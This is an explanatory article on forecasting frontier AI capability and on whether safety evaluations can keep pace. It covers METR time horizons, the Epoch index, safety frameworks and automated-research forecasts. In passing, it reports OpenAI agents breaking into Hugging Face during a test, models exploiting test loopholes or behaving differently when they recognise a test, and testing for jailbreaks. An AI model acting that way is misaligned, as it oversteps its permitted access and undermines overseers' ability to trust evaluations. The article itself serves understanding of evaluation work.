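# Near-Term Forecasts of Frontier AI Capability and Whether Safety Evaluation Can Keep Pace

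## What is being forecast and what safety evaluations do

A forecast of frontier AI capability estimates what the most capable general-purpose AI models will be able to do at some future date, usually within the next few years. A safety evaluation tests whether such a model could cause serious harm, or whether the measures meant to prevent that harm work. The two are connected because protective measures take time to build. A developer that expects a dangerous ability in three years will probably not have its protections ready if the ability appears in one.

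### Models, agents and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer, and gets its behaviour mostly from training on data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Unreleased models count because developers use them for their own research and software before most outsiders can examine them.

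An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again without step-by-step human direction. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. The same model can answer questions in one product and work as an agent in another, so what it can do depends partly on its tools and scaffolding. A multimodal system handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. Some robots run on multimodal models that turn camera images and spoken commands into movements.

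A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models with one another and over time. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of difficult mathematics problems. Many forecasts start from benchmark results. Some forecasters extend a trend in the scores, or in a derived measure such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. Others estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as the full automation of AI research.

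Benchmarks measure performance under artificial conditions, and Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in tests and in ordinary use the "evaluation gap". One cause is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions and the model may have memorised the answers. Most developers do not track or disclose contamination.

### Three kinds of safety evaluation

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model can do if someone directs it towards harm. In early August 2026, OpenAI tested the ability of Astra, then an unreleased model, to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the level of ability at issue, which a model can reach in either of two ways, both without human guidance. It can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, at every level of severity, in many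 well-defended critical systems. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. After a few days of testing, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had.

Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A model may be able to write an attack program but never use one unasked. Testers typically put the model in a simulated situation where it could deceive or sabotage, and record how often the model does either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes plans for systematic assessments of the behavioural patterns of its model Claude. The assessments would use interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, and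 red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries to check whether the auditing methods work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, an incident that was a matter of propensity as much as of skill.

Safeguard tests measure which attacks a model's safeguards withstand. These safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, and security against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Testers attack the safeguards and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past them. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme, in which outsiders hunt for jailbreaks, and wants its internal testers to become better at finding them than all the programme's participants combined. This goal compares two groups of attackers, presumably because nobody can count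 the jailbreaks that remain undiscovered.

How much each kind of test matters depends on how capable the model is. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) described the safety case for the models of that time as an inability argument, meaning that they were safe because they could not yet do the dangerous thing, or not reliably. Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that develops tests of dangerous capability, expected developers to need other arguments soon, based on monitoring, control and the model's own inclinations. By the time of Astra, OpenAI could no longer rely on an inability argument for cybersecurity, and its September assessment also covers robustness against abuse, alignment and monitoring.

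### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a test. Testers rewrite the instructions, supply better tools, let the model compute for longer, or train it further on similar tasks. These changes can have a large effect. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model named s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computation for each answer, with no change to the model itself.

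The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model completes a task 5% of the time, and the person using it can tell a good result from a bad one. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A tester who allows one attempt will report 5%, which understates what a patient attacker could achieve.

A test without elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because ability is the best result that any way of using the model would produce, and a test tries only a few of those ways. A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Careful elicitation narrows the gap between measured and actual ability but doesn't quite close it, because users may later find a method that the testers missed.

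In an October 2024 self-review, included in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had lacked even basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts) and prompting the model to reason in steps. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously understated results to be low. It had also finished a round of tests three days past a three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A longer interval allows better tests but means relying on older results.

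A low score is not enough to show that a model cannot do something. Painter contrasts a company that merely explores its model's abilities with one that sets increasingly hard tasks until the model starts to fail, which gives some evidence for an upper bound on those abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, published a proposal to pair each danger level with a "limit eval", the hardest evaluation of the relevant ability. If a model fails the limit eval despite good elicitation, it is probably below the danger level.

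### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy that links these thresholds to safeguards and to decisions about training and release. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

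The basic rule is that if tests show a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if the safeguards were missing, it would pause deployment or development, or add further precautions such as more precise tests.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

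Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

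One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates research, and a model can meet it in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly stems from automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To apply the doubling test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which is itself a sort of forecast.

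Frameworks of this type appeal to people who disagree about the speed of progress. Painter argues that they sidestep the dispute because, if the sceptics are right and dangerous abilities are far off, no model crosses a threshold and the policy requires no action. This argument works for the rule itself but less well for the preparations, which have to begin before a model reaches the threshold. How early they have to begin depends on how fast one expects progress to be.

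A developer needs to know that a threshold is coming before its models reach it, because the preparations take months. In October 2024, Anthropic was still building the safeguards its next thresholds would require, including four layers of defence against misuse. Painter recounts a warning that start-ups with about 30 employees might have to halt their research and move everyone to information security to meet the higher requirements.

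Several methods are meant to provide the warning. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags that a model may be nearing a critical level. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, discusses leading indicators of emerging abilities and advises developers to consider planned increases in model size when scheduling tests.

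Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin in training scale between the model under test and a dangerous one. How long this margin lasts depends on the speed of progress. If scale grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it lasts about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.82 years). If scale grows 81-fold a year, it lasts about five months. By October 2024, Anthropic had acknowledged that it could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, and it was relying on observation and rough estimates.

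OpenAI had little warning with Astra. It had assessed earlier models at the High level, and it made its announcement within days of the first striking test results. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as its framework required, because the safeguards were not yet in place. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in part of its training for models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, and many Astra workloads were still waiting for security upgrades. The Hugging Face incident also contributed to the slowdown, so the threshold does not account for all of the delay.

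### Four senses of keeping pace

Someone who asks whether evaluation can keep pace with capability may mean any of the following:

- Difficulty: there are tests hard enough that the best models still fail them. Once a model passes everything, testers can no longer put an upper limit on its ability. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult".
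- Validity: the results reflect what a model can do and would do in real use. They may not if the model exploited a loophole in the test, or behaved differently because it could tell the test from ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that both have become more common.
- Timeliness: the results arrive before the decision they should inform, whether that is to start a training run, to use a model inside the company or to release it.
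- Readiness: the safeguards that a threshold calls for are in place when a model crosses it.

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. OpenAI had its first results on Astra well before release, but its safeguards were not ready for the development work under way at the time.

People disagree about how fast AI will progress and about whether safety evaluation is adequate. These are separate questions, since someone can expect very fast progress and still believe that evaluation will cope, or expect slow progress and think the tests are already inadequate because they measure the wrong things. Bengio and colleagues consider everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030, and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. They are also unsure whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. OpenAI is more hopeful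 about safeguards because it expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would let safeguards grow along with capability.

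## How capability trends are measured and extended

People who disagree about the speed of AI progress mostly argue from the same two measurements. One is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Forecasters plot one of these against the models' release dates, fit a curve and extend it. Their forecasts depend on the quality of the measurement and, beyond the next year or so, on the curve they choose.

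### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a collection that covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and they take a person from about a minute to about 30 hours. Seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. METR wrote the other 66, which take a person less than a minute, because models from before 2023 fail at anything longer. One of these short tasks asks which of four files is a shell script and takes about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats after inferring the rules from examples, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run up to 30 times faster. A program scores every attempt.

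METR then times people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, let them work in the same environment as the models, and paid bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The geometric mean suits completion times because they are roughly log-normal, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains. Of about 460 attempts on HCAST tasks, METR could use 286. For tasks with no usable successful attempt, its researchers estimated the length.

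These lengths can be too short or too long. Counting only successes makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since people who would have needed longest tend to give up or fail. But METR thinks its lengths probably overstate the time an expert needs, because the people it hires know much less about the surrounding project than someone who works on it every day.

Next, the models attempt each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and the current procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that four similar tasks count as much as two unrelated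 ones.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope. The larger the slope, the faster p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 minutes to 20 adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two.

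Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. On a 16-hour task, two doublings longer, it is about 23%. For an 80% chance of success, σ(x) = 0.8, so x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes.

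The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the curve's slope stays the same from model to model, the ratio is constant and the two horizons double at the same rate. In the 2025 data, the doubling times were 212 and 213 days. The 99% horizon on the example's curve is 71 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

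The logistic curve is a convenient shape rather than a theory of why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, compares the logistic curve with an exponential one, which assumes that a model has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, measured in human time. The two curves rank the models in much the same order and give horizons of similar size, but a 50% horizon of 4 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 77 minutes on the exponential curve and 48 minutes on the logistic curve.

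### What a horizon does not mean

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) opens with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR originally estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, the results were unanimous 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.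 A horizon therefore depends more on which tasks a model can do than on chance variation between attempts, and retrying a failed task helps less than it would if attempts were independent.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a competent person who is new to the project. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as its maintainers did, so eight hours of contractor time correspond to between 27 and 96 minutes for a maintainer. METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in a day, and warns against reading it as the ability to automate jobs.

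Separate pieces of work do not add up to a longer task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people could share them out. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Horizons also vary by subject. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

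### Successive estimates of the doubling time

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. For 13 leading models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon grows a little more than threefold a year.

METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228, and it more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also compared doubling times under the old and new versions for different starting years:

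| Models released since | Time Horizon 1.0 (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure usually quoted from the new version is a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, measured from 2023. The original seven months was measured from 2019, so the gap between the two figures does not by itself show a large acceleration. Measured from 2019, the two versions agree, partly because METR reused its earlier values for the three oldest models instead of retesting them. On the old tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 shortens the doubling time by 31 days, and changing the tasks shortens it by another 34.

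The second reduction came from lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions of the task suite share 155 tasks, so they are not independent measurements.

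A third version followed on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used a further set of tasks called TH2 and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgment.

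METR needed longer tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that its 1.1 suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Near that limit, small decisions in the analysis noticeably change the estimates. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

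The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon because all the models face the same tasks. An unusually easy batch raises every horizon together without changing the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

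An error of that size, a factor of 2.3, is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts a forecast by only about five months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. A tenfold error would shift it by 14 months. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. The public data cannot rule this out.

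### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They start from a table of benchmark scores in which most models have taken only some of the tests, and look for numbers that best reproduce the table under this formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all three sets of values together. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each, so the index can span years in which older benchmarks went out of use.

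On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 (both invented for illustration), a model with a capability of 150 scores σ(1), or 73%, and one at 155 scores 82%. A model at 180 already scores 98%, and five more points of capability add less than one percentage point. The benchmark therefore barely distinguishes between models at that level, and their capability has to be estimated from harder tests.

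Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling all of these values and halving the slopes. The zero point and unit size are therefore conventions, and a ten-point gain means nothing in itself. Nguyen and Fithian describe the loss of an interpretable scale as the tradeoff for being able to combine many benchmarks.

Forecasters interpret score points by converting them into METR's time horizons. If the best score rises by about 14 points a year and each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about 5 points, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. This agrees with the trend since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1.

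The agreement is reassuring but isn't fully independent evidence, because the figure of 5 points per doubling comes from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons. The calculation therefore mainly confirms that the two measures have moved together. The result is also sensitive to that figure and would be 3.4 months with 4 points per doubling or 5.1 months with 6. Both measures draw heavily on tasks that a program can score, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores far exceed what models achieve in real research work.

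### Does each doubling add the same difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible curve f, which can bend but never falls and is the same for every model:

p = σ(α − β × f(log₂ t))

Here α is the model's ability, and the data determine the shape of f. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any more difficult for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

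To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models on some families of tasks and predicted the results on others. Their predictions beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the correction barely changes current estimates.

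It does change the horizons estimated for past models, and it puts some of the GPT-4 generation outside METR's own 95% confidence intervals. The 50% horizon is the time at which f reaches α ÷ β, so where f is flat, a small gain in ability changes the horizon a lot. The same sensitivity may help explain why METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped so sharply when METR changed the tasks.

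Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their fit does not use release dates. They also plotted the abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. The straight line on METR's chart may therefore reflect a steady rise in ability, which METR's formula converts into hours at a fixed rate. That rate fails between 2 and 30 minutes but works tolerably elsewhere.

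Forecasts of very long horizons assume that the relationship between human completion time and task difficulty holds for longer tasks. The tasks in the re-analysis end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer ones to follow the same line. If difficulty levelled off again between a week and a month of human work, for example, horizons would rise rapidly through that range even if the underlying ability improved no faster than before. If difficulty rose more steeply there, horizons would appear to stall while models kept improving. The TH2 tasks extend the range, but estimated human times test the relationship less well than measured ones.

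### Why the choice of curve matters

On an exponential curve, the doubling time stays the same. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each doubling time is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling.

These curves can all pass close to the same points. The table below uses invented numbers for a frontier whose 50% horizon has grown from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 160 hours, and on the faster-than-exponential curve each doubling takes 5% less time than the last.

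| Curve | Two years ago | One year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped | 15 minutes | 2.1 hours | 16 hours | 77 hours | 142 hours |
| Exponential | 15 minutes | 2.0 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 15 minutes | 1.7 hours | 16 hours | 234 hours | 6,700 hours |

The curves differ by at most about 25% over the past two years. METR's interval for GPT-5 in Time Horizon 1.1 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, a fourfold range, so a few such measurements could not distinguish the curves. Two years ahead, the lowest forecast is just under a month of full-time work (167 hours) and the highest is more than three years.

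METR prefers an exponential curve because it fit the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is one kind of faster-than-exponential curve. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the trend, but there may still be one, since an S-shaped curve would also look exponential at this stage.

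The data since then are harder to interpret. In both versions of METR's suite, the doubling time is shorter when measured from 2023 than from 2019, and shorter still from 2024. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce that pattern, but so would a single increase in an otherwise steady growth rate around 2024. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because the second implies no further acceleration. Moss argued in a February 2026 LessWrong post that METR's data are not enough to distinguish between such trajectories.

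The causes of the change offer some guidance that the curve does not. Epoch AI looked for breaks in trend and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, suits these fields because programs can check the answers automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark without external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 1.1 results, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and has less room to expand. The November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but a trend fitted over several years would be slow to show one.

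Whether capability growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. If 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, then a steady gain of 14 points a year and a doubling every 4.3 months describe the same progress, which is a straight line on one chart and an exponential on the other. Extending either trend gives the same forecast, although the exponential looks more dramatic.

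## The case that progress is accelerating because AI speeds up AI research

Some forecasters think AI progress is already accelerating because AI now does part of the research that produces the next AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, holds this view, as do many of METR's staff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adopted it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics.

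### How the loop works and what it needs

Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement. If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. For example, if a gain in capability used to take 12 months and AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, the gain takes about seven months. If the resulting model raises research to three times the original speed, the next gain of the same size takes four months. Each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build its successor.

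The loop works only if AI speeds up most of the research process, because the parts that stay slow soon limit the overall speed. If coding is half of the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Better models must also contribute noticeably more than their predecessors, and new ideas must not become harder to find faster than AI adds research effort. Finally, no other input can run short. Researchers test most ideas by training models, so a company with unlimited AI labour could still have to wait for computing power.

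### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses a simulation called the AI Futures Model, whose first version appeared in December 2025, to forecast dates based on this argument. The simulation tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as how many times the older model's computing power the older algorithms would have needed to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

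The feedback comes in through the efficiency of the software:

growth rate of S = RE ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, and β sets how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. RE is research effort, the product of experiment throughput and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given research effort produces. Growth therefore stays the same if the resulting better AI also doubles research effort. It speeds up if research effort more than doubles, and slows if research effort rises by less.

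In the model, AI replaces the researchers it outperforms. The company's average research taste rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment. A revision in August 2026 made very sudden acceleration less likely by including the need to train a new model before the company benefits from better software.

The group forecasts two milestones on the way to full automation. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

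The first version of the model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April 2026 these had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Because of Time Horizon 1.1 and the latest models, both forecasters had also shortened their estimates of how long horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

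Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. This change is a judgment about what the milestone requires, and it removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's rate.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The group had doubts about relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially with effective compute, and the answer can change the forecast enormously. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways to anchor the model, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it prefers, on coding uplift.

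Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. For example, an uplift of 1.5 has a remainder of 0.5, which grows to 4 after three doublings, for an uplift of 5. If the uplift itself doubled three times, it would reach 12.

A simple version of the forecast uses Kokotajlo's median estimates of a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

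The forecast date depends more on the present uplift and its doubling time than on the required uplift. A present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 makes the date almost a year later. A doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five makes it about six months earlier. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, adds only three or four months. The choice of threshold therefore matters less than it did with time horizons, but the forecast now needs a reliable measurement of how much AI helps today.

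In surveys of Anthropic's staff, self-reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The benefit, meaning uplift minus 1, therefore doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened their estimate of the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. They assume that employees probably overstate their uplift, but this would not change the doubling time if everyone overstated the benefit by the same factor throughout.

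Experiments have produced much lower figures. METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used early-2025 AI. In a later study, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because developers tended to stay out of the study, or withhold tasks from it, when they expected AI to help most.

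According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift across all technical work would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. The post considers such an uplift very unlikely. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argued in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in merged code still implies that coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity.

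In the August update, the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Each forecaster then weighted the three methods. The resulting medians, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The uncertainty was much larger than the differences between these medians, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

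### METR's findings at Anthropic

Forecasters at the time had to infer AI's effect on research from surveys and public test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to its summary, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before,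 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

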